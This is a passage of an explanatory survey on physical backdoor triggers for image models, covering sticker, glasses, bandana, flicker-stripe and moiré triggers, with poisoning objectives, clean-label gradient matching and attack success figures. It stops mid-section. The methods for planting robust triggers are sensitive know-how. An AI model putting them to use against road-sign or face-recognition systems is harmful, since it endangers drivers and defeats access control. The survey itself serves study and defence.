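# Physical Backdoor Triggers: Objects, Lasers, Hidden Inks and Event-Camera Signals

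## What a backdoor is and how a trigger reaches a model through a sensor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns in training. When a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. The model behaves as its owner expects on all other inputs. Most early research used digital triggers, which an attacker adds to the data after the sensor has recorded it, for example by altering a block of pixels in an image file. A physical trigger is something in the world, such as a sticker on a road sign, a spot of laser light or a sound in a room, and it reaches the model only through a camera, microphone or other sensor.

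The standard example of a backdoor uses road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US signs that classifies an ordinary stop sign correctly but labels it a speed limit sign when it carries a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. "Speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants. The backdoor reduced accuracy on signs without the sticker by less than 1%. A car that relied on this classifier could stop correctly at ordinary stop signs but drive through a junction where someone had put a Post-it note on the sign.

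Ordinary testing does not catch this backdoor. Gu and colleagues imagine a buyer who tests the classifier on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy clears a threshold. None of those images contains the sticker, so the accuracy score does not measure the sticker's effect. *StepTrigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors in legged robots, gives the same reason why standard validation can miss them.

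### How training plants the rule

Gu and colleagues trained a single ordinary network both to classify signs and to output the attacker's label whenever the sticker was present. They did this mainly by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data, each showing the trigger and carrying the attacker's label. An attacker could instead use a second network to detect the sticker and a final layer to output the attacker's label when it does, but the buyer usually specifies the architecture and would notice the extra parts.

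Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, who tested worn objects such as sunglasses as triggers for face recognition, write the resulting training problem as two sums:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The first sum runs over $n$ clean examples $x_i$ with their true labels $y_i$. The second runs over $m$ triggered examples $x'_j$, all with the target label $y_t$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output fits the label. Wenger and colleagues use cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label.

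A small share of poisoned images can account for most of the total loss. If a model already reads signs well and gives each clean sign's true label a probability of 0.99, each clean sign adds about 0.01 to the loss. A triggered stop sign adds about 4.6 if the model gives the attacker's target label a probability of only 0.01. *LaserGuider* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 16,130 clean images and 806 triggered ones in its laser experiment on traffic signs. With those counts, the clean images would add about 160 to the loss and the triggered ones about 3,700. Although clean images outnumber triggered ones twenty to one, the triggered ones make up most of the loss until the model has learned the attacker's rule. Xu and colleagues also kept the unaltered original of every poisoned picture in the set, under its true label, so the model can tell the two versions apart only by the trigger.

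The developer runs normal training on whatever the dataset contains, and the data supplies the second sum, so nobody has to write the two-part formula into the victim's software. Careful tuning doesn't do much to prevent the backdoor, at least in the face-recognition experiments by Wenger and colleagues, where the learning rates that gave a low loss on clean photographs also embedded the backdoor.

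### Counting the poison and scoring the result

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, but researchers calculate it in two ways. Wenger and colleagues divide the number of altered examples, $m$, by the total number of clean and altered examples, $n+m$. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of clean examples alone, $n$, as do Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) in *Flashy Backdoor*, a study of event cameras (sensors whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of taking full frames). The choice hardly matters at low rates. Xu and colleagues added 806 altered copies to 16,130 clean images and report a rate of 5%, while dividing by all 16,936 training images gives 4.8%. It matters more at the 25% rate that Wenger and colleagues use for most of their tests, which would be 33% if they divided by the clean examples alone.

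Two measures describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, leaving out inputs that already belong to that label. Neither is very informative alone. A model that answered "speed limit" to every picture would have a perfect attack success rate, but a simple test on clean inputs would reveal the problem.

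The second measure, attack success, excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, and this is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues chose "stop and yield" as their target label and removed the genuine "stop and yield" signs before counting. A model they trained on clean data then scored 96.8% for clean accuracy and 0% for attack success, the ideal baseline. In the face-recognition study, the corresponding clean models score about 10% for attack success, probably because the count included photographs of the target person. The study had ten volunteers, so an accurate model would correctly label one triggered photograph in ten as the target. Excluding those photographs would barely change scores near 100%, but it would lower one reported score for the weakest trigger, clip-on earrings, from 69% to about 66%.

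### From the scene to the model

In *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) trace the path an image takes from the road to the model. The image of a Post-it note on a stop sign, for example, passes through many stages before it reaches the model.

Light from the note passes through one or more lenses and meets a colour filter array, a mosaic that lets each light-sensitive element respond to only one colour. The common Bayer pattern has one red, one blue and two green elements in every block of four. Some car cameras replace most of the coloured elements with clear ones and so record less colour, which matters for a trigger that stands out mainly by its colour. A readout circuit then converts the analogue measurements into digital values, line by line in many sensors. The chip may correct faulty pixels, compress the range of brightness and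 remove some noise. An image signal processor reconstructs full colour at each pixel, usually reduces the number of bits, adjusts colour and tone, and may crop, shrink and compress the picture. The model receives its input only after these steps. Software often also uses the finished image to set the exposure of the next ones.

Digital triggers are added after the sensor readout, in most experiments directly to the array of numbers that goes into the model. To use one against a working car, an attacker would need access to the car's image processing while it drives. Kühr and colleagues point out that attacks so late in the chain often require breaking into other components first. Physical triggers enter at the start of the chain, through the scene or the sensor. In the scene, the trigger is an object or light falling on an object. An attacker can also disturb the sensor from outside, with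 sound that moves an adjustable lens or with flickering light that leaves stripes in the image when the sensor reads line by line. *GhostImage* (2020), a paper on remote attacks against cameras, treats interference with the camera's perception separately from changes to the object. Both count as physical triggers here because the attacker doesn't touch the data in either case.

The same division applies to other sensors. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), the attacker can only make a sound that the microphone picks up along with other sounds, and cannot edit the recording. The attacker also does not know what the speaker will say and cannot time the sound to a chosen moment in the recording.

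A trigger is physical if it reaches the model through a sensor during the attack. The attacker can still add the trigger to the training examples digitally, which avoids having to take many photographs. Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto training photographs and found that people wearing the real objects set off the backdoor about as reliably as the pasted versions did. Xu and colleagues used computer-drawn laser spots for training and real ones only for the test.

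Some recent attacks are physical in a different sense and fall outside the definition because their triggers don't have to pass through a sensor. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker activates by causing a fault in the chip that runs the model. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is the tiny difference in numerical results between one processor and another.

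### What distance, angle and light do to a trigger

A digital trigger can be identical in every image, down to the pixel, but a physical trigger's appearance changes with the camera's distance and angle. When the camera's distance from a sign doubles, a mark on the sign appears half as wide and covers a quarter of the area in the image. Xu and colleagues photographed their signs from 5 to 30 metres away, and a mark of fixed size covers one thirty-sixth as many pixels at 30 metres as at 5. A system that crops and enlarges the sign will restore the mark's size but not the lost detail. From 60 degrees off to the side, a flat sign and any mark on it appear half as wide as they do from the front.

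Sunlight, shadow and weather alter the light that leaves the scene, and exposure determines how much of it the sensor can record. A pixel that receives too much light gives its maximum value, and differences in colour disappear. In the laser experiment, the model missed some spots that were too bright or too dim. One overexposed blue spot looked like the slanted arrow on a different sign, and the model gave that sign's label instead of the one the attacker intended.

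Wenger and colleagues tested the later part of the chain by adding blur, compression and noise to their test photographs in software. With larger objects, the bandana and the sunglasses, attack success stayed high even where the model had begun to misidentify people without a trigger. For some smaller triggers, attack success fell along with accuracy on people without a trigger. These results are good evidence of how image quality affects triggers, but weaker evidence of how triggers would work on roads, because software blur does not reproduce a low sun or a sign seen from the side. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion from the wider literature, that object triggers work under many conditions but remain sensitive to placement, viewpoint and imaging quality. In response, later attackers vary the trigger's size and add simulated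 physical noise during training, so that the model learns to recognize the trigger across a range of appearances.

### What the attacker has to control

Papers differ widely in what they assume the attacker can do before the model goes into use. The weakest assumption is that the attacker supplies some of the training data. In the face-recognition study, this attacker can add mislabelled photographs but cannot control training and does not know the model's weights. Xu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who publishes an entire poisoned dataset for developers to download and may know which architecture they will use.

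How modest the assumption is depends on how much of the training data must be poisoned. Wenger and colleagues describe a small number of samples, but their attacks needed 15 to 25% of the training data. In their small collection, 25% is roughly 140 photographs, which one person could take in an afternoon. If the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned photographs rather than their number, the same attack on a dataset of a million would need 250,000 poisoned photographs.

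An attacker who controls training has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The firm can add poisoned examples, change the training settings or set weights by hand, as long as the network has the agreed architecture and passes the customer's accuracy check. Riaño and colleagues list related attacks that tamper with the weights, the network's structure or the training code without changing the training data.

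The third possibility is to publish a trained model and wait for someone to download it. The backdoor may then have to survive further training by the model's new owner. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier to classify Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. Model-sharing sites have made this method more familiar since 2017, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* names uploading to Hugging Face as one way to distribute a backdoored model.

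However the backdoor is planted, the attacker must also present the trigger to the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. For a physical trigger, controlling test data means putting up the sticker, aiming the laser or playing the sound where the right sensor will record it. A sticker must also stay in place until the intended car arrives, and *FIGhost* (2025) points out that it affects all other cars that pass in the meantime. Published attack success rates don't account for these difficulties. A 90% rate means the attack works nine times in ten once the model has been poisoned and the trigger is in front of the camera, so the chance of success in practice must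 be lower.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor attack involves tampering with the training. Both kinds of attack have used stickers on stop signs, so the sticker alone does not show which attack it belongs to. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models, while a backdoor is something the attacker puts there. They also doubt that preventing adversarial examples would remove backdoors, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

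To fool a model without a backdoor, an attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits the model's existing weaknesses, and the pattern may look odd. Kühr and colleagues rate most of the printed and sculpted attacks in their survey as low risk, largely because they require detailed knowledge of the model, special equipment or expert skill. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose almost any object as the trigger and do the difficult work beforehand, and whoever places the trigger at the roadside doesn't need to understand the model. However, someone must already have had access to the training data or the model.

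A laser can be used to fool a normal model or to trigger a backdoor. An earlier method called AdvLB adjusts a laser beam until a normal model makes a mistake, while Xu and colleagues train a model to connect a laser spot with one particular sign. Both attacks can look like coloured light on a traffic sign, but showing the same pictures to a model trained on clean data distinguishes them. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the clean model never gave the attacker's label, while the final backdoored models gave it more than 90% of the time.

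## From pasted pixels to stickers and everyday objects, 2017 to 2021

### A sticker on a stop sign

The road-sign experiment in *BadNets* was almost entirely digital. Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, which came with a box around each sign and a label for its type: stop, speed limit or warning. To make poisoned copies, they pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, depending on the version, near the bottom of the sign. Each trigger was about as large as a Post-it note would look there. They used the boxes to scale the trigger to the sign, but they had no data on the signs' angles, so a sign photographed from the side got a trigger that still faced the camera. The model was Faster R-CNN, a detector that first finds regions of an image likely to contain an object and then classifies them.

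All three triggers worked when pasted onto test images. The backdoored models classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs, 93.7% of those with the flower and 94.2% of those with the bomb. On signs without a trigger, an honestly trained model averaged 90.0% accuracy, while the backdoored models averaged 89.3% (yellow square), 90.2% (flower) and 87.1% (bomb). But accuracy on genuine speed limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed these drops, which did not show in the average.

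A sticker also makes a sign somewhat harder to classify for a model without a backdoor. That model's accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried the yellow square. In a second version of the attack, which aimed for any wrong label, the backdoored model's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most of the drop.

Gu and colleagues tested a real sticker only at the end of their study. They put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a real note can activate a backdoor learned from pasted squares, but it gives no success rate for other distances, angles or lighting.

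They found groups of units in the sign model's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. These units account for much of the damage after retraining on Swedish signs. Plain retraining produced a model that was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on triggered ones, a difference of 13 points. When the attacker first multiplied the weights feeding those units by 20, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, compared with 70.2% for a model without the backdoor. The average drop of 25% reported in the paper's abstract fits this strengthened version.

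### Glasses as the trigger

A few months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, applied the idea to face recognition and assumed a much weaker attacker, who does not train the model, does not know its architecture and has not seen the rest of the training data. In their example, an office uses face recognition in place of badges. An insider slips a few dozen images into the training set and later gets into restricted areas by wearing a particular pair of glasses.

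They trained the DeepID network from scratch on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. For the poisoned images, they pasted a picture of purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses onto faces and gave them the target person's label. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned images produced an attack success rate of around 90%. Those images made up about 0.01% of the whole collection, or 0.05% of the 115,470 images used in each training pass. An identification counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, a stricter test than usual. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model.

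The number of poisoned images the attacker needed depended on the model and the object. Chen and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a network already trained on a large set of clean faces. With this model, 115 poisoned images gave 86.3% success and 230 gave 93.1%. In another test on DeepID, they pasted faint glasses onto the training images, so that a person checking the data would be less likely to see them, and used solid glasses for the attack itself. Fifty-seven images were still enough for purple sunglasses but gave only 7.25% success for large black-framed glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the sunglasses attack on DeepID and reached 100% success, again with glasses pasted onto the images.

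For a physical test, Chen and colleagues took 50 photographs of five friends, each from five angles in real sunglasses and again in real reading glasses. They found that training on pasted glasses alone was not enough, and that the poisoned data also had to include real photographs of people wearing the glasses. To test on an unfamiliar face, they trained on the photographs of four friends, plus edited images, and tested on the fifth. With sunglasses, the attack worked on every photograph of two friends after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. Reading glasses did worse, although with 80 or more poisoned images the attack worked on at least one of each person's five photographs. It also worked on some photographs taken so far from the side that little more than the side of the glasses was visible. These results are encouraging for the attacker, but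 each success rate rests on only five photographs, which is too few to be reliable.

### When the trigger moves

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, measured how closely a trigger has to match the one in the training data. They used two image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images. The trigger was a three-by-three square of black and grey pixels in one corner. The attack success rate was 100% when the square was exactly where it had been in training, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced success sharply, while brightening them made little difference. Flipping the whole image left to right, which moves the square to the corner on the other side, cut success to 1.1% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34.

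Two or three pixels is less than a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture. A sticker on a sign can easily shift that far in the image when the camera moves, so a backdoor this sensitive to the trigger's position would be of little use on a road.

An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), had already asked whether defenders could exploit this sensitivity and how attackers could overcome it. The attacker's answer follows from how the model learns. If every poisoned image has the same square in the same corner, the model can reach a low loss by checking those nine pixels and nothing else. It could also learn to recognise the square anywhere in the picture, but the loss would be no lower, so nothing in training favours the more general rule. Li and colleagues therefore transform each poisoned image at random whenever training uses it. The attacker's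 objective becomes:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poisoned}}^{(\theta)}\,\cup\,D_{\text{benign}}}\;\ell\big(C(x;w),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $C$ is the model with weights $w$, and $\theta$ describes one random transformation, such as a flip or a slight shrinking with blank pixels added around the edge. $D_{\text{poisoned}}^{(\theta)}$ is the set of poisoned images after that transformation, and $D_{\text{benign}}$ is the set of clean images. The inner average is the ordinary training loss, and the outer one averages it over all the transformations the attacker expects. Training on every possible version of every image would take too long, so the attacker draws one transformation at random each time. A model that responds to the square in only one corner fails on the flipped and shifted copies, which raises the loss. To lower it, the model has to respond to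 the square in all the positions that training produces.

This worked almost perfectly in software. Shrinking the test images by four pixels and padding them at random reduced the ordinary attack's success rate on VGG-19 to 1.6%, but the attack with varied triggers stayed at 100%. Varying the trigger did more harm to a method that poisoned fewer images, lowering its success on unaltered test images from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19, although it raised success on shrunken images from 3.7% to 90.9%. These tests favour the attacker because they used the same kinds of transformations as training. Li and colleagues also printed some triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and photographed them from different distances. The varied trigger worked on all of them and the fixed one failed, but Li and colleagues don't say how many pictures they used.

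Their result may also explain why the Post-it note worked in *BadNets*. The US signs appeared at many sizes and angles, and the pasted square grew and shrank with them, so the training data already contained a lot of variation.

### Ten volunteers and seven objects

Wenger and colleagues carried out the first large test with real objects in both the training and the test photographs. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, of which 535 had no trigger and 2,670 had one of seven objects. The objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used three networks already trained for face recognition on large public collections, VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50, and retrained the final layers to recognise the volunteers. Each volunteer took a turn as the target, and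 the table below gives the averages when 25% of all training images were poisoned. The first number in each pair is the attack success rate and the second is clean accuracy, both in per cent. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy was 99 to 100%.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 96 / 90 | 98 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
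| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 95 / 92 | 99 / 90 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 95 / 93 | 99 / 90 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 81 / 94 | 95 / 97 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 98 / 94 | 99 / 100 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 85 / 63 | 58 / 89 |

Six of the seven objects gave success rates above 90%, except white tape on DenseNet. Sunglasses were the best choice for an attacker, since they worked on all three networks and barely reduced accuracy. The dots and tattoos worked as often, but on DenseNet and ResNet50 they reduced clean accuracy to between 90% and 93%, which a careful owner might notice.

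Several smaller tests suggest that the result does not depend on having only ten people in the dataset. Wenger and colleagues added photographs of 65 public figures, which the attacker could not alter, and chose the target from among those figures. Sunglasses, tattoos and the bandana still succeeded at least 97% of the time, while the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. Sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95% with up to 500 people. The bandana's success rate was 95% in stills from new videos of volunteers wearing it. A yellow smiley sticker worked as a trigger about 90% of the time in a separate model for everyday objects, such as backpacks and coffee mugs. Four defences designed for digital triggers failed on the face-recognition backdoors.

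Pasted triggers were enough for training in this study, but not in the physical test by Chen and colleagues. Their pasted glasses were faint, and their poisoned images made up far less than 1% of the training data, compared with as much as 40% in the later study. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and neither study separates the two.

### Why earrings did worse

The earrings were about as large as the tattoos, so their size does not explain their poor results. Wenger and colleagues tested the effect of position. They edited the images to move the earrings to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, then trained new models. On VGG16, the earrings rose from 69% to 99%, while the bandana fell from 98% to 72% and the sunglasses from 99% to 81%. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the model's output also suggested that position mattered,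 since even a model with the earring backdoor relied mainly on the face. The networks had already learned from large face collections to use the eyes, nose and mouth, and retraining the last layers gave them little chance to learn to use an ear or a neck.

On DenseNet, however, objects off the face kept high success rates, at 86% for earrings, 95% for the bandana and 100% for sunglasses, but clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 82%. Wenger and colleagues think that a model that can't easily use the object learns to associate facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target's label, and so misidentifies people who aren't wearing the object. Its mistakes on clean photographs did tend to be the target's name. If they are right, some of the attack's apparent success on DenseNet comes from the model predicting the target too often, whether or not the trigger is present.

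### Accidental activation

A backdoor is more likely to activate when no attacker is present if its trigger is a common object, such as a hat or scarf, than if it is a rare sight, such as a flower stuck to a stop sign. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often. These false activations could lead the model's owner to look for a backdoor, possibly before the model goes into use.

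The sunglasses backdoor seemed much more selective. The 26 accessories activated it about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the volunteers happened to wear ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs, which gave the model examples of non-target people with something over their eyes. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

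How selective a trigger is therefore depends partly on the clean data. Chen and colleagues reported that the wrong glasses never activated their backdoor. Their 1,283 people from YouTube videos probably included many who wore glasses, which could explain the result. An attacker can also make a trigger more selective deliberately. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, accidental activation of the bandana backdoor fell considerably, though not to zero.

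They conclude that an attacker needs an object distinctive enough not to set off the backdoor by accident, but ordinary enough not to attract attention. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to get training images of ordinary objects without taking new photographs. Large public image collections contain many pictures in which two objects appear together, and an attacker can relabel those pictures so that one of the objects becomes the trigger. But an object that common in existing photographs will also appear in front of a working camera without an attacker's help.

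### Training on simulated distance, angle and light

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) objected that Wenger and colleagues' study with ten volunteers covered only ideal conditions, with people facing the camera at a suitable distance and triggers that looked almost the same in training and testing. The objection is partly fair, because Wenger and colleagues describe their images as mostly well-lit, straight-on headshots, though they also varied the surroundings and tested some video.

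Xue and colleagues proposed PTB ("physical transformations for backdoors"), which uses the same principle as the varied trigger on CIFAR-10 but chooses changes that imitate how photographs vary when taken with a real camera. In each round of training, it alters the poisoned photographs to simulate a different distance, viewing angle, head tilt or brightness, and adds noise. Each photograph has a 50% chance of staying unaltered in a given round, so that the backdoor also works under ordinary conditions.

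They tested PTB on a VGGFace network trained to recognise 100 people from 100 photographs each. The poisoning rate was 0.5%, or about 50 images if they calculated it from the 10,000 training photographs. The journal version, Xue, He and colleagues, in *PTB* (2022), gives attack success rates for three triggers on two face datasets under difficult physical conditions:

| Trigger | YouTube faces, without PTB | YouTube faces, with PTB | VGG Face, without PTB | VGG Face, with PTB |
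|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 5% | 78% | 21% | 78% |
| Triangle | 11% | 82% | 20% | 86% |
| Glasses | 9% | 79% | 13% | 85% |

Success with PTB reached 100% under simple conditions, so difficult conditions still lowered it by roughly 15 to 20 points. The rates without PTB are also a reason to be cautious about the earlier studies, because a backdoor trained on a few similar photographs may do very well when tested on more of them and then fail most of the time once the angle or light changes.

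Xue and colleagues present PTB as data poisoning, but altering the images afresh in every training round requires control of the training procedure. An attacker who can only contribute images would have to supply many altered copies in advance. Developers often do part of this work themselves, because they routinely flip, rotate and shift training images to improve accuracy, which also gives the model more varied triggers to learn from. Wenger and colleagues did this with both clean and poisoned photographs.

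### Poisoning without false labels

In the face attacks described so far, the poisoned images have false labels, which anyone who looks through the data can notice. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested whether an attacker could avoid this. Their poisoned images are correctly labelled photographs of the target person without sunglasses, with only faint changes to the pixels. At test time, the model should recognise one particular person as the target when that person puts on the sunglasses. They limited the attack to one person because innocent people could activate a trigger that worked for everybody, and might report the fault.

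Their most successful method, gradient matching, relies on the way training changes a model's weights. Each example pushes the weights in a particular direction, given by the gradient of the loss. The attacker knows the victim's architecture and has photographs of the impostor in sunglasses. With a model of the same kind, the attacker calculates the direction $g_{\text{adv}}$ that would make it give those photographs the target's name. The attacker then adjusts the pixel changes $\delta$ on the target's photographs until ordinary training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction, $g_{\text{poi}}$:

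$$\min_{\delta}\;\left(1-\frac{g_{\text{poi}}(\delta)\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{poi}}(\delta)\|\;\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions and equals 1 when they are the same. A limit on how much any pixel may change keeps the alterations faint. When the developer trains on the altered photographs, the weights move roughly as they would if the data contained mislabelled pictures of the impostor in sunglasses.

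Dao and colleagues collected 21,238 images of ten new volunteers and seven objects and tested the attack on a ResNet50 network pretrained on a large face dataset. They tried sunglasses as the trigger on five randomly chosen pairs of impostor and target. Altering 5% of the target's photographs gave success rates from 85.0% to 99.4% when pixels could change by up to 16 levels out of 255. A limit of 8 levels made the changes harder to see but the attack much less reliable. One pair still reached 97.2%, but the other four ranged from 0% to 22.7%. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. If each of the ten people had the same number of pictures, the altered photographs would make up about 0.5% of the whole training set.

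The attack was much weaker on animals. Dao and colleagues tried to make a ResNet18 network misclassify cats photographed with a tennis ball as five other species. Even with 10% of the target species' pictures altered and the looser pixel limit, the attack succeeded 36.3% of the time for tapirs and less than 24% for the rest. They suggest that sunglasses work better because they cover the eyes, which a face-recognition model needs, while a tennis ball leaves the cat's features visible.

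Accidental activation remained a problem, and Dao and colleagues added a term to the attacker's objective to make the model less sensitive to the object when other people wear it. For the pair that still reached 97.2% under the stricter pixel limit, the model already gave the target's name to 26% of the impostor's photographs in sunglasses, even without triggered photographs in the training data. Dao and colleagues suspect that the target's own eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses. The success rate dropped sharply after they removed the training photographs that most resembled the trigger.

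## Triggers made of flicker, sound and electrical interference, 2020 to 2023

People can see sunglasses and stickers, and these triggers have to be in place whenever the attacker wants a wrong output. From 2020, several groups tried signals that people do not notice, such as lamp flicker too fast to see, sound too high to hear, and interference on the wires inside a camera. An attacker can switch these signals on and off, as later attackers did with laser spots on traffic signs and flashes recorded by event cameras.

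### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Most phone cameras and webcams have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of pixels one after another. A lamp that flickers faster than about 70 cycles a second looks steady to people, but some rows collect light mostly while the lamp is on and others mostly while it is off. The picture then has bright and dark stripes across it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, write the light collected by pixel $j$ in row $i$ as:

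$$Q(i,j)=\alpha_{ij}\int_{t_i}^{t_i+t_e}\pi(t)\,dt$$

Here $\pi(t)$ is the brightness of the light at time $t$, $\alpha_{ij}$ describes how much of it reaches the pixel, $t_i$ is when row $i$ starts its exposure, and $t_e$ is the length of the exposure. Every row has the same $t_e$ but a different $t_i$, so under a flickering lamp the rows collect different amounts of light. If the exposure lasts a whole number of flicker cycles, the amounts are equal and the stripes vanish. A long exposure covers many cycles and leaves only faint stripes. Steady daylight also weakens the stripes by adding the same amount of light to every row. The camera sets its own exposure, so the attacker doesn't fully control what the trigger looks like.

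Li and colleagues chose stripes because the first layers of face-recognition networks respond mainly to edges and colours. They also made coloured stripes by flickering red, green and blue LEDs separately. People still see the mixture as one constant colour.

In this scenario, the attacker installs the lamp in a room where an employee will register for face recognition. The registration photographs then contain stripes and carry the employee's correct name, without the attacker editing any file or label. When the attacker later stands under a similar lamp, the system should identify the attacker as the employee.

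Li and colleagues tested two kinds of system and call both attacks backdoors, but only the first fits the usual definition. In the first, the owner retrains a face-recognition model on the registration photographs, and the model can learn to connect stripes with the employee. The second, face verification, usually involves no retraining. The model converts the registered photograph and the new one into two lists of numbers and accepts the person if the lists are close enough. Its weights never change, so it learns no hidden rule, and the attack works only if a model trained on clean data produces similar lists for two different faces when both have stripes. This is closer to an adversarial example.

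They first drew the stripes onto existing photographs in software. For the retrained model, they used 40 training photographs of each person and made striped versions of 20 photographs of the victim. The striped versions amount to about 0.5% of the training images in PubFig, a collection of public figures with 105 people in this test, and about 0.04% in the YouTube collection, which had 1,283 people. They counted an attack as a success if any of three attempts worked.

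| System | Retrained on striped photographs | Success, single-colour stripes | Success, coloured stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, PubFig | Yes | 76.6% | 88.6% |
| VGGFace, YouTube faces | Yes | 72.9% | 86.0% |
| SphereFace | No | 34.1% | 81.7% |
| Baidu (commercial) | No | 16.8% | 88.1% |
| Clarify (commercial) | No | 65.3% | 85.2% |

Allowing three attempts raises these figures. If the attempts were independent, 88.6% would correspond to about 51% for a single attempt. Retraining hardly changed the models' accuracy on people other than the victim. The stripes hid some faces from the software that locates faces before recognition. In the YouTube collection, it found only 74 to 79% of the striped faces.

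Attacks succeeded much less often in the test with real lamps. Li and colleagues photographed five participants, who formed ten pairs of attacker and victim, with two models of phone. Between 10% and 40% of the attacks succeeded. In one setting, 20% succeeded with the lamp a metre from the phone, and none did at a metre and a half. The attacker cannot choose where the stripes fall, because their position depends on when in the flicker cycle the camera takes the picture. Automatic exposure can also make the stripes' width and contrast differ between the registration photograph and the attacker's.

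All the real-lamp tests used face verification, and none used a model retrained to learn the stripes as a trigger. They show only that a lamp can put usable stripes into a photograph. Their 10 to 40% should be compared with the simulated verification results, which reached 82 to 88% with coloured stripes.

Flicker can also defeat a face-recognition system that nobody has tampered with. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) uses the same row-by-row exposure to stop a system from finding a face or matching it to the right person. Ordinary fluorescent lamps also leave stripes in photographs from some cameras, so a system that rejected every striped photograph would turn away legitimate users.

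### Moiré patterns on clothing

Moiré is the coarse, wavy pattern that often appears in a photograph of a finely striped shirt or a computer screen. The pattern is not on the shirt. It arises because the sensor samples the scene on a regular grid of pixels, which is too coarse to record the fine texture correctly. If a texture repeats $f$ times per pixel, the picture shows a pattern that repeats this many times per pixel:

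$$f_{\text{seen}}=\left|f-\operatorname{round}(f)\right|$$

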